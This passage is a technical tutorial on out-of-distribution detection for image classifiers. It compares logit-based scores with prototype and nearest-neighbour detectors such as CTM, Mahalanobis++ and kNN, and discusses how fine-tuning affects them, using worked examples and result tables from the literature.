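# Prototype and nearest-neighbour detectors for out-of-distribution inputs, and how fine-tuning affects them

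## What an out-of-distribution detector has to do

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising inputs that fall outside every class in a classifier's training data. An ordinary classifier cannot do this by itself, because it can only answer with one of those classes. *Nearest Neighbor Guidance for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and Teoh, 2023) gives the example of a network whose two classes are cat and dog. Given a photograph of a fox, the network still returns one of those labels, possibly with a probability above 90%. An OOD detector is an extra check that computes a number from the network and uses it to decide whether to accept the label.

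Inputs of the kind a classifier was trained on are in-distribution (ID). For image classification, *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, defines an image as out-of-distribution (OOD) when its true class is not one the classifier was trained to recognise. For a network trained to classify cats and dogs, a blurry photograph of a dog is therefore ID, and a sharp photograph of a fox is OOD. Under this convention, a detector that flags the blurry dog has made a mistake, even if the person running the system would have wanted the warning.

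Some OOD inputs are much harder to detect than others. The fox is *near* OOD because it resembles the training classes, while a page of printed text would be *far* OOD. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), defined near-OOD images as those that differ from the ID images only in meaning, and far-OOD images as those that also differ visibly in style. This distinction works for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where pictures of house numbers are plainly far OOD. It works less well for ImageNet-1k, whose 1,000 classes cover so much that almost anything resembles one of them. For ImageNet-1k, Zhang and colleagues instead grouped the test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them, so "near" there means roughly "hard to detect".

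The near and far labels vary between papers. Zhang and colleagues count the nature photographs of iNaturalist as far OOD for ImageNet, but Park and colleagues cite a classification that counts them as near. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) measure distances between datasets with CLIP, a separate model of images and text, and sort them into near, mid and far. On that scale, the house numbers are only mid OOD for CIFAR-10.

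### From an image to a score

An image classifier of the usual kind has two parts. The *backbone* turns an input $x$ into a vector $z = h(x)$, the input's *feature*, which commonly has several hundred to a few thousand entries. The *classification layer* then computes one raw score, or *logit*, for each class $k$:

$$f_k(x) = \langle w_k, z\rangle + b_k$$

Here $w_k$ is a weight vector belonging to class $k$, $b_k$ is a constant, and the angle brackets stand for the inner product. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that sum to 1:

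$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}}$$

The classifier's confidence about the fox follows from this formula. Suppose the fox produces logits of 3.1 for cat and 6.4 for dog. Softmax gives dog a probability of about 0.96, because there is no third class to take any of the probability and the exponential turns a moderate gap between logits into near-certainty. If the logits were equal, each class would get 0.5, so low confidence can reveal a fox, but only if its feature is close to the boundary between cat and dog. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

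A *post-hoc detector* takes the trained network as it is, without changing any weights, and computes a single score $S(x)$ from its feature, its logits or both. With the score oriented so that higher means more familiar, the rule is:

$$\text{accept } x \text{ as ID if } S(x) \ge \tau, \text{ otherwise flag it as OOD}$$

The threshold $\tau$ is usually set to accept a large share of known ID inputs, often 95%. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) also requires calibrating the detector without OOD examples, which is realistic because novel inputs are not available in advance. A flagged input can go to a person or a cautious fallback.

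### Three scores from the classification layer

The simplest detectors use the logits alone. Three of them serve as baselines in nearly every comparison:

$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$$

$$S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) = \max_k f_k(x)$$

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = T\log\sum_k e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the baseline. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) proposed the maximum logit. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed the third score, the negative energy. The paper defines an input's energy as the negative of the expression above, so that familiar inputs have low energy. $T$ is a temperature parameter, set to 1 here.

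The three are close relatives. At $T=1$,

$$\log S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = S_{\text{MaxLogit}}(x) - S_{\text{energy}}(x)$$

so MSP depends only on the differences between logits and drops their overall level. Compare the fox with a real dog whose logits are 7.7 and 11.0. The gap is 3.3 in both cases and MSP is 0.96 in both, but the maximum logit is 6.4 for the fox and 11.0 for the dog, and the negative energies are about 6.44 and 11.04. Liu and colleagues show a real pair of this sort on a CIFAR-10 network. An ID photograph and a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, with negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

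MSP has a second weakness, which grows with the number of classes. ImageNet has many near-identical classes, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that a classifier spreads its probability over them. If three terrier breeds each get a logit of 12 and the other classes get negligible probability, an ordinary terrier has an MSP of only 0.33, even though its maximum logit is still 12.

None of the three scores measures how far the input lies from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that MSP can approach 1 as an input moves away from the data. A ReLU network, the standard type built from linear maps and cut-offs at zero, divides its input space into finitely many regions and acts as a single linear map plus a constant within each. If an input $x$ is multiplied by a large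 enough factor $\alpha$, it enters a region that it never leaves as $\alpha$ grows further, and every logit then changes linearly with $\alpha$. Unless two classes have identical weights in that region, for almost every direction of $x$ one logit has a larger slope than the rest, so its lead grows without limit and MSP tends to 1. If the largest slope is positive, the maximum logit and the negative energy also grow without limit.

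Pixel values have a fixed range, so an image can't be scaled up indefinitely, and Hein and colleagues note that the theorem does not apply directly to images. A milder form of the same problem occurs at the classification layer, though. Each logit includes an inner product of the feature with a weight vector, so doubling the feature's length doubles that part of the logit. In *A Cosine Similarity-based Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) observed that OOD inputs can have long features, which inflates their scores. For example, a layer trained only to separate cats from dogs treats a point far out on the dog side of the boundary as extremely dog-like.

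Distance-based detectors measure how close an input's features lie to a typical example of some class, or to the nearest stored training examples. In a toy experiment, Park and colleagues found that classifier confidence and neighbour distance fail in different regions. Confidence was correctly low in the narrow gap between two classes, where near-OOD inputs turn up, but far too high in the empty space outside them. Neighbour distance worked well in that outer space but failed to detect inputs in the gap.

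### Measuring a detector with AUROC and FPR95

Researchers mostly report two numbers, which we can compute for a small invented example. Suppose twenty ID images score 3, 8, 10 and every whole number from 12 to 28, and five OOD images score 1, 5, 9, 11 and 14.5.

| OOD image's score | ID images that score higher | Accepted at a threshold of 8? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | no |
| 5 | 19 | no |
| 9 | 18 | yes |
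| 11 | 17 | yes |
| 14.5 | 14 | yes |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, equals the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. With 20 ID images and 5 OOD images, there are 20 × 5 = 100 pairs. The ID image scores higher in 20 + 19 + 18 + 17 + 14 = 88 of them, so the AUROC is 88%. A tie would count as half a pair. A detector that guesses at random gets 50%.

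FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. Here, 95% is nineteen of the twenty ID inputs, which puts the threshold at 8. Three of the five OOD images score at least 8, so the FPR95 is 60%.

The same scores give an AUROC of 88%, which sounds respectable, and an FPR95 of 60%, which does not. FPR95 depends heavily on the few lowest-scoring ID inputs. If the ID image that scored 8 had scored 4, the threshold would fall to 4 and the FPR95 would rise to 80%, while the AUROC would fall by only one point, to 87%. Real results also show FPR95 changing much more than AUROC. When Liu and colleagues replaced MSP with energy on a CIFAR-10 network, the average FPR95 fell from 51.0% to 33.0%, while the average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9%.

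There is a trap in the definition of FPR95. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the class to be found, which turns the measure round: it becomes the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the invented example the detector would have to catch all five OOD images, and it would flag six of the twenty ID images along the way, an FPR95 of 30% where the other definition gives 60%. AUROC comes out the same either way, which makes it the safer number to carry across papers. (Other metrics exist, for instance ones that also count ordinary misclassifications.)

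Hendrycks and colleagues found that MSP and the maximum logit performed almost equally on CIFAR-10, with AUROCs of 90.1% and 90.2%. With 365 scene classes, the maximum logit did better, reaching 85.8% compared with 76.0% for MSP. Later results on ImageNet-1k complicate this comparison. *Don't Replace, Complement* (Shin and Kim, 2026) reports the following average AUROCs for ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and for two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T.

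| Score | ResNet-50, near | ResNet-50, far | ViT-B/16, near | ViT-B/16, far | Swin-T, near | Swin-T, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0 | 85.2 | 73.5 | 86.0 | 76.8 | 86.3 |
| Maximum logit | 76.5 | 89.6 | 68.3 | 83.5 | 75.7 | 84.8 |
| Energy | 75.9 | 89.5 | 62.4 | 79.0 | 73.2 | 81.3 |

On the convolutional network, the two newer scores clearly beat MSP on far OOD and make no real difference on near OOD. On both transformers they do worse than MSP everywhere, energy by the largest margin. The formulas are the same in every column, so the networks must cause the reversal.

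Near-OOD inputs also remain hard for all detectors, including distance-based ones. Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) built *Fi-ImageNet-1k* from 655 images in ImageNet's validation set that experts found to belong to none of its classes. They tested 21 post-hoc detectors on eight strong classifiers, and the best combination of detector and classifier still accepted 64.4% of these images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

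### Four states of a backbone

The quality of every score above depends on the underlying network, and networks are trained in different ways. A backbone *trained from scratch* starts from random weights and learns only from its labelled task. For example, the ResNet-50 in the *Fi-ImageNet-1k* comparison was trained from scratch using only ImageNet-1k labels.

The other three states begin with *pretraining* on a larger or more general collection of data. A *frozen* backbone keeps its pretrained weights unchanged. A detector can use its features even if the backbone has no classification layer for the task. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) did this in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, across 59 pairings of backbone and task in vision and language. *Linear probing* trains a new classification layer on top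 of the frozen backbone. *Full fine-tuning* trains that layer and also updates every weight in the backbone.

Linear probing trains a new output layer but leaves the backbone's features unchanged, so any score computed from features alone, including distance-based scores, is the same as with a frozen backbone. Only logit-based scores need the new layer. Full fine-tuning changes the features. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) showed in a simplified linear model that full fine-tuning changes features only along directions present in the training data. Across ten datasets, full fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy on in-distribution data and 59% on shifted data, compared with 83% and 66% for linear probing.

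However, they use "out-of-distribution" differently, to mean unusual inputs whose correct label is still on the list. Accuracy on these inputs does not show how fine-tuning affects detection. If fine-tuning moves the features of dogs a lot and those of foxes only a little, the two groups could end up further apart or closer together.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier found that a score based on typical class features ranked among the best for mid and far OOD on a convolutional network trained from scratch, but contributed less on a fine-tuned vision transformer. They suggest that fine-tuning a large pretrained transformer partly reshapes the class features the score relies on. This is plausible, but the two networks differ in architecture as well as training, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes. Other evidence suggests that fine-tuning does not always hurt such scores. Rozumnyi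 and colleagues tested eight classifiers, five of them fully fine-tuned, and on four of those five a score based on distance to class means had the lowest FPR95.

The question is which scores based on distance or similarity in feature space detect OOD inputs well, and whether they keep their advantage over logit-based scores after the backbone is fine-tuned. The cleanest evidence would come from testing one backbone before and after fine-tuning, with the same detectors and test images.

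## Comparing an input with a typical example of each class

The simplest distance-based detectors keep one vector per class, a *prototype*, and measure how close a new input's feature comes to the nearest of them. Class Typical Matching (CTM), which Nguyen and colleagues proposed in 2023, is about as plain a version of this idea as possible. It works on a trained classifier, in three steps:

1. Pass the training images through the backbone and average the features of each class $k$ to get its mean, $\mu_k$.
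2. Compute the new input's feature $z$ and the cosine of the angle between $z$ and each mean.
3. Keep the largest cosine as the score.

$$S_{\text{CTM}}(x) = \max_k \frac{\langle z, \mu_k\rangle}{\|z\|\,\|\mu_k\|}$$

The double bars stand for a vector's length, or norm. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, whatever their lengths.

Step 1 runs only once. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1k, the detector stores 1,000 means of 2,048 numbers each, regardless of the number of training images. The threshold is the only setting to tune.

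### From the maximum logit to an angle

CTM is a close relative of the maximum logit. An inner product equals the two lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the vectors, so a logit splits into four parts:

$$f_k(x) = \|w_k\|\,\|z\|\cos(w_k, z) + b_k$$

The weight length $\|w_k\|$ and the bias $b_k$ are fixed for each class, whatever the input. The feature length $\|z\|$ depends on the input and affects the score, but it multiplies the cosine of every class equally, so it does not indicate which class the input resembles. CTM drops both lengths and the bias, keeps the cosine, and replaces the weight vector $w_k$ with the class mean $\mu_k$.

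Ignoring the lengths of the features can change which input looks more familiar. Suppose two classes have the prototypes (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), a familiar input has the feature (0.9, 0.1, 0), and a novel one has (3, 3, 3). The novel input looks more familiar by largest inner product, which is 3 for the novel input and 0.9 for the familiar one. Dividing these by the feature lengths, about 5.20 and 0.906, gives cosines of 0.577 and 0.994, so the familiar input now ranks higher.

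CTM ignores feature length, so it can't flag an input that is unusual only in how weakly or strongly the network responds to it. For example, the feature (0.01, 0, 0) has a cosine of 1 with a class prototype that points in the same direction, even if every training feature has a length close to 1.

### Class means or classifier weights

The derivation changes both the lengths and the prototype, and Nguyen and colleagues checked how much the choice of prototype matters. They used a DenseNet (a convolutional network) trained on CIFAR-100, the 100-class counterpart of CIFAR-10. The unmodified network reached an average AUROC of 80.28%. Using cosines with the classifier weights lowered this to 75.01%, and using cosines with the class means raised it to 89.11%, so the whole gain on this network came from switching to means.

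One reason this can happen is that a classifier's weights only have to separate the classes, while a class's mean describes all its features, including those it shares with other classes. Suppose dogs have the mean feature (1, 0, 2) and cats (0, 1, 2), where the third entry responds to fur. Fur does not distinguish the two, so the weights might be (1, −1, 0) for dog and (−1, 1, 0) for cat. A furless novel object with the feature (1, 0, 0) then has a cosine of 0.71 with the dog weights, while a typical dog, with exactly the mean feature, has only 0.32. With the dog mean, the cosine is 1 for the typical dog and 0.45 for the novel object.

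Weights are sometimes a reasonable choice. *Decoupling MaxLogit for Out-of-Distribution Detection* splits the maximum logit into a cosine part and a length part, and its experiments suggest that the score works mainly because of the cosine and that the length makes it worse. This seems to conflict with the DenseNet result. A likely explanation is that networks differ in how closely their weights align with their class means, and that the choice between the two matters less when they align well.

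Both versions are also called "CTM" in the literature. In the benchmark by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, "CTM" is the version with classifier weights, and "CTMmean" is the original score with class means. Their "CTM" results are therefore not for the method that Nguyen and colleagues tested. Here, CTM always means the version with class means.

Techapanurak (2020) proposed a cosine score before either version, in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Cosine Similarity*. CTM doesn't require changes to the network or its training, but Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, list Techapanurak's method among those that do.

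### The original CTM experiments

Nguyen and colleagues ran their CIFAR tests on DenseNet-101 networks trained only on ID data, with six OOD sets: house numbers, textures, and four collections of scenes. Each test used equal numbers of ID and OOD images, and they averaged the results over five runs. For ImageNet, they tested a ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2, a smaller convolutional network, on four OOD sets. Each cell below gives the average FPR95, then the average AUROC.

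| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.7 / 92.5 | 80.1 / 74.4 | 73.5 / 79.0 |
| Energy | 26.6 / 94.6 | 68.5 / 81.2 | 62.4 / 84.9 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 31.4 / 89.2 | 55.4 / 82.7 | 63.6 / 71.0 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 16.6 / 96.7 | 42.3 / 87.6 | not reported |
| CTM | 18.2 / 96.4 | 41.8 / 89.1 | 52.8 / 84.4 |

On the CIFAR sets, CTM clearly beat the logit-based scores and roughly tied with k-nearest neighbours, which compares an input with individual training examples. The neighbour method had some advantage because the authors tried several numbers of neighbours and reported the best result. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, CTM outperformed k-nearest neighbours by much more, with an average FPR95 15.43 points lower.

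CTM did much better than energy on textures but worse on scenes. With MobileNetV2, it accepted only 14.5% of the texture images, against energy's 58.1%. On the two sets of scene photographs, it accepted 71.3% and 78.9%, against energy's 62.7% and 69.4%. Without the textures, CTM's average FPR95 would be 65.6%, slightly worse than energy's 63.8%. On CIFAR-100, CTM likewise accepted fewer textures than energy (20.4% against 84.2%) but more images from Places365, a scene collection (88.4% against 79.2%).

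CTM's lead over energy depends heavily on which OOD sets are averaged. CTM looks excellent on images that don't resemble any object class, but mediocre on scenes, which may well contain familiar objects. The DenseNet and MobileNetV2 were trained only on their ID data, so their results are not evidence about fine-tuned networks.

Detection performance also depended on the depth in the DenseNet from which features were taken. On CIFAR-100, the layer just before the classification layer gave the best AUROC, 89.1%, compared with 80.4% for features taken after the third dense block. On CIFAR-10, those two depths performed almost equally well. Features from before the first dense block did little better than chance on either dataset.

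Nguyen and colleagues support the method with a theoretical argument too, based on an influence kernel. This is a function of two inputs that measures how strongly training on one affects the network's output for the other. The connection with features is easiest to see in the classification layer. Suppose the network takes one small gradient step, with step size $\eta$, on a training image with feature $z'$ and label $y'$. With the usual cross-entropy loss, and ignoring the biases, the logit of class $k$ for a test input with feature $z$ then changes by

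$$\Delta f_k = \eta\,\big(\mathbf{1}[k = y'] - p_k(x')\big)\,\langle z', z\rangle$$

where $p_k(x')$ is the probability the network gave class $k$ for the training image, and the bracketed 1 equals 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. If $z$ is at right angles to $z'$, the training image has no effect on the test input at all. A low similarity to every class mean thus suggests that the training data had little to do with the network's answer, which is a good reason to distrust it.

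This makes the score less arbitrary, but the paper's argument establishes only a correlation, and only under assumptions. It doesn't limit how many novel inputs the detector will accept. A fox shares most of its features with dogs, so the dog images strongly influence the network's answer for it, even though that answer is wrong. Influence can also be low for a rare kind of dog.

### Mahalanobis distance

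CTM treats all directions in feature space alike, but the features of one class may vary widely in some directions and hardly at all in others. The same deviation can therefore be ordinary in one direction and very unusual in another. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account. Müller and Hein credit its use for OOD detection to Lee and colleagues (2018), who applied it to features from several depths of the network. Most researchers now use only the features just before the classification layer.

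The method begins with the same class means as CTM and adds a covariance matrix, which records how the training features spread around their own class means. With $N$ training images, where image $i$ has feature $z_i$ and label $y_i$:

$$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k\sum_{i:\,y_i=k}(z_i-\mu_k)(z_i-\mu_k)^\top$$

The distance to class $k$ and the score are then

$$d_k(x) = (z-\mu_k)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k), \qquad S_{\text{Maha}}(x) = -\min_k d_k(x)$$

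Strictly, $d_k$ is a squared distance, but squaring doesn't change the ranking. Suppose features have two entries, with a variance of 4 along the first and 0.25 along the second. A feature 3 units from the mean along the first axis has $d_k = 9/4 = 2.25$. A feature 1.5 units from the mean along the second axis has $d_k = 2.25/0.25 = 9$, which is four times as large even though the feature is closer to the mean in Euclidean distance.

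The formula corresponds to a model in which each class's features follow a multivariate Gaussian (normal) distribution and all classes share one covariance matrix. Under that model, the log-density of a feature within class $k$ is $-\tfrac{1}{2}d_k(x)$ plus the same constant for every class. Ranking inputs by Mahalanobis score is therefore the same as ranking them by the density of their features under the best-fitting class.

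The classes share a covariance matrix partly out of necessity. For a feature with 1,024 entries, the matrix has more than half a million distinct numbers, and ImageNet-1k has at most about 1,300 training images per class to estimate them from. Pooling all the classes gives more than a million images, but it assumes that the features of terriers, teapots and volcanoes all vary in the same way. Müller and Hein note that nobody has yet made more flexible Gaussian mixtures work as post-hoc detectors at this scale.

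### Subtracting what all images have in common

Ren and colleagues found that the Mahalanobis distance often fails on near-OOD inputs, and proposed a repair in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (2021). Their *relative* Mahalanobis distance fits one more Gaussian to all the training features together, ignoring the labels. If $d_0(x)$ is the distance under this background model, the new score is

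$$S_{\text{rel}}(x) = -\min_k\big(d_k(x) - d_0(x)\big)$$

Subtracting the background distance removes strangeness that is unrelated to class. In an invented example, a dog photographed in odd light has a distance of 60 from the dog mean and 58 from the background, while a fox in ordinary light has distances of 45 and 30. The plain distance ranks the fox as more familiar, because 45 is less than 60. The relative distance is 2 for the dog and 15 for the fox, so it correctly ranks the dog as more familiar. Statistically, the score compares the input's likelihood under the best class with its likelihood under ID data in general.

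Ren and colleagues tested the score on images (CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10), on dialogue-system requests whose intent was not on the system's list, and on genetic sequences. The AUROC rose by up to 15% on the genetic data.

Later results on ImageNet classifiers suggest that the fix helps with near-OOD inputs but does little for others. Müller and Hein found that it lowered the FPR95 of SwinV2-B, a transformer, from 58.2% to 48.2% on NINCO, a near-OOD set checked by hand to exclude images of ImageNet classes. On iNaturalist, where the plain distance already accepted only 3.5% of the images, the FPR95 did not change. Averaged over 44 models and five OOD sets, the fix improved the FPR95 by less than one point.

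### What feature length does to the distance

Another fault of the plain distance causes large differences between good classifiers. SwinV2-B is more accurate on ImageNet than a ViT-B/16 trained with augreg, a recipe combining data augmentation and regularisation (87.1% against 84.5%). Yet with the Mahalanobis score, SwinV2-B accepted 58.2% of the NINCO images and the ViT only 31.3%. Müller and Hein traced the difference to feature length.

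If a class's features followed a Gaussian in a thousand dimensions, their lengths would be nearly the same, because many independent fluctuations average out. Müller and Hein drew artificial features from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B's features and confirmed that their lengths barely varied. The network's real features varied greatly in length, both within and between classes. Their spread around the mean also differed more between classes than a shared covariance allows. The ViT's features fit the Gaussian model much better in both respects.

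Over the training set, the distance of a feature from its own class mean averages exactly $D$, the number of entries in the feature. A plain grey image that hardly activates the network has a feature close to zero, so its distance from class $k$ is about $\mu_k^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$. If that is less than $D$ for even one class, the grey image is closer to a class mean than a training image typically is to its own. Once a feature is long enough, the distance grows with the square of its length.

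This bias is the opposite of the logits' bias, which tends to make long features look familiar. On SwinV2-B, Müller and Hein found that inputs with short features looked familiar and inputs with long features looked novel, whether they were ID or OOD. Detection improved when they artificially lengthened the OOD features and got worse when they shortened them, which is fairly direct evidence that length itself drives the score.

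Their remedy, Mahalanobis++, is to divide every feature by its length before doing anything else:

$$\hat z = \frac{z}{\|z\|}$$

The means and the covariance are then computed from the normalised training features, and test features are normalised in the same way. This made the spreads of SwinV2-B's classes more similar, cutting a measure of their mismatch from 0.26 to 0.12. It also fixed the blank-image problem. In a test on 17 sets of very simple synthetic images, a detector failed on a set if it accepted at least 10% of the images. The plain distance failed on 5 sets with one network, 10 with another and 14 with a third, while Mahalanobis++ failed on none.

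The table gives FPR95 averaged over five OOD sets, from the same experiments. The first four networks had pretraining on ImageNet-21k, a larger collection.

| Network | Maximum logit | Mahalanobis | Relative | Mahalanobis++ | Relative, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 35.3 | 41.6 | 36.9 | 26.7 | 30.6 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.9 | 21.0 | 24.4 |
| DeiT3-B/16 | 52.0 | 39.8 | 37.9 | 32.5 | 32.7 |
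| ViT-B/16, augreg | 34.6 | 25.7 | 30.8 | 28.3 | 31.5 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8 | 49.5 | 62.5 | 52.0 | 70.4 |
| Average of 44 models | 49.0 | 42.5 | 41.8 | 34.9 | 38.9 |

For SwinV2-B, the Mahalanobis distance loses to the maximum logit by about six points with raw features, but beats it by almost nine after the features are normalised, with no change to the network's weights. A poor result for a prototype score may therefore reflect the lengths of the features rather than the layout of the classes.

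Normalisation helped on 41 of the 44 models. Two of the three exceptions are augreg transformers, whose feature lengths caused few problems to begin with, so discarding the length made results two or three points worse. The third is the ResNet-50 in the table. Both of its normalised scores are worse than the raw ones, by almost eight points for the relative version. Normalisation also helped on CIFAR-100, where the average FPR95 over eight networks fell from 52.5% to 44.1%.

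Mahalanobis++ is also closer to CTM than the formulas suggest. For a normalised feature, the ordinary squared distance to a class mean is

$$\|\hat z-\mu_k\|^2 = 1 + \|\mu_k\|^2 - 2\|\mu_k\|\cos(z,\mu_k)$$

If all the class means have the same length, the mean with the smallest distance to an input also has the largest cosine similarity to it, and the two scores rank inputs identically. Mahalanobis++ also uses the covariance, which describes how much features vary in each direction within a class. This seems to help, since Müller and Hein report that Mahalanobis++ outperformed plain cosine similarity in every case they considered.

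Feature length can still be a useful signal, but its meaning depends on how the network was trained. Nguyen and colleagues saw OOD inputs with long features. Other researchers found that OOD features are typically shorter than ID ones, but Müller and Hein showed that this does not hold in general. In *Simple and Effective Out-of-Distribution Detection via Cosine-based Softmax Loss*, Noh, Jeong and Lee (2023) trained classifiers with a cosine-based loss and then combined feature length with the Mahalanobis distance. Their detector matched or beat the best existing methods. Relying on length is much riskier with a network that someone else trained without such a loss.

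The Mahalanobis family also does relatively well on harder images. On the benchmark by Rozumnyi and colleagues, one of its members was the best detector, or within 2.3 points of the best, for every classifier. But even EVA02-L, the classifier with the best results on other OOD sets, had an average FPR95 of 65.0% on this benchmark, compared with 21.2% on those sets.

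## Comparing an input with its nearest training examples

A class mean summarises a class well only if the class's features form a single group around it. A k-nearest-neighbour detector doesn't need that assumption, because it keeps the training features themselves and measures how far a new input lies from the closest of them. The standard version comes from Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*. It works on a trained network:

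1. Pass the training images through the backbone and divide each feature by its length.
2. Store the resulting vectors, which form the *feature bank*.
3. Compute the new input's feature, normalise it in the same way to get $\hat z$, and measure its distance to every vector in the bank.
4. Sort these distances and take the $k$-th smallest.
5. Flag the input if this distance exceeds the threshold.

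The score is the negative of this distance:

$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\|\hat z - \hat z_{(k)}\|$$

where $\hat z_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th nearest vector in the bank. The formula contains no class labels.

Later papers use the same name for slightly different scores. *Catalyst* (2026) describes an average over the $k$ nearest distances and mentions no normalisation, while *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) uses the cosine distance to the $k$-th neighbour. Sun and colleagues found that averaging made little difference, but that leaving out normalisation ruined the detector.

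### Distance and angle give the same ranking

For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance depends only on the angle between them:

$$\|\hat z-\hat z'\|^2 = \|\hat z\|^2 + \|\hat z'\|^2 - 2\langle \hat z,\hat z'\rangle = 2 - 2\cos(z,z')$$

The distance falls whenever the cosine rises. The $k$-th nearest vector is therefore also the $k$-th most similar by cosine, and both measures rank test inputs in the same order. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *OODD*, use this equivalence to speed up the search, since a graphics processor can compute many cosines in one matrix multiplication. (It is exact for the $k$-th neighbour. Averaging $k$ distances can give a slightly different ranking from averaging $k$ cosines, because of the square root.)

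Nguyen and colleagues say that CTM differs from k-nearest neighbours because it uses the cosine, while k-nearest neighbours uses Euclidean distance. This difference mostly disappears in the version of k-nearest neighbours by Sun and colleagues, which also ignores feature length and compares angles. The two detectors still differ in that CTM compares an input with a class mean, while k-nearest neighbours compares it with a single training example.

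### A class with two clusters

Suppose a class called "vehicle" contains equal numbers of cars and boats. In a two-dimensional feature space, the cars' vectors all point at 0 degrees and the boats' at 80 degrees, so the class mean points at 40 degrees, where there are no training images. Now suppose a novel object's vector points at 40 degrees and an ordinary car's at 2 degrees.

| Input | Cosine with the class mean | Cosine with the nearest training example |
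|---|---|---|
| Novel object, 40° | 1.0 | 0.766 |
| Ordinary car, 2° | 0.788 | 0.999 |

A detector that compares inputs with the class mean scores the novel object as a perfect vehicle and the car as a doubtful one. A detector that uses the single nearest training example correctly ranks the car as more vehicle-like than the novel object.

Real classes aren't this tidy, but they aren't single round clouds either. Sun and colleagues ran a statistical test of normality on their networks' features, and every class failed. It is less clear how much this matters in practice. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, CTM beat the neighbour score comfortably, so describing each class by its mean can't have hurt detection much there.

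### The original experiments

Sun and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1k. They trained each network once with the ordinary cross-entropy loss and once with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls the features of images from the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. They tested on five OOD sets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet. Each cell gives the average FPR95, then the average AUROC.

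| Score | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, contrastive | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 38.0 / 93.1 | not reported | 58.4 / 86.2 | not reported |
| Mahalanobis distance | 37.9 / 86.5 | 16.5 / 97.2 | 87.4 / 55.5 | 63.2 / 80.1 |
| k-nearest neighbours | 29.2 / 94.6 | 11.1 / 97.9 | 54.7 / 84.4 | 38.5 / 90.9 |

The neighbour score does better on average than the Mahalanobis distance in all four columns, but not on every OOD set. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the Mahalanobis distance did better on three of the five sets, including house numbers (an FPR95 of 9.2% against 28.0%). Its average was worse because it accepted 67.7% and 83.5% of the images in the other two sets, both collections of scenes.

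With ordinary training on ImageNet, the neighbour score had a lower average FPR95 than energy only because of the texture images. It accepted 10.9% of them, compared with 53.7% for energy, but did worse than energy on each of the other three sets. Without the textures, its average FPR95 would be 68.9%, against 60.0% for energy. CTM's results also depended on the textures in this way.

Sun and colleagues also report that their nearest-neighbour detector beat the best baseline, ODIN, by 18 points of FPR95 on ImageNet. However, they used a network with contrastive training for their detector and one with ordinary training for ODIN. When both use ordinary training, the lead is under two points, so most of the 18 points came from the change in training.

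They also tested a ViT-B/16 fine-tuned on ImageNet-1k. The neighbour score again beat the Mahalanobis distance on all four OOD sets, with an average FPR95 of 38.0% against 63.2%. Neighbour distances can evidently still be useful after fine-tuning, though the paper has no results for the same backbone before fine-tuning.

Normalisation had the largest effect of any design choice. On the contrastive ImageNet network, it cut the FPR95 by about 61 points; without it, the detector accepted nearly every OOD image. This happened because the network's feature vectors were longer for ID inputs than for OOD inputs. For example, the vectors for an ID input and its nearest neighbour might both have length 10 and be 20 degrees apart, while an OOD input's vector has length 2 and is 60 degrees from a neighbour of length 3. The raw distances are 3.47 for the ID input and 2.65 for the OOD input, so the OOD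 input looks more familiar. After normalisation, the distances are 0.35 and 1.00, so the ID input is correctly ranked as closer to the training data.

### Choosing $k$ and the size of the bank

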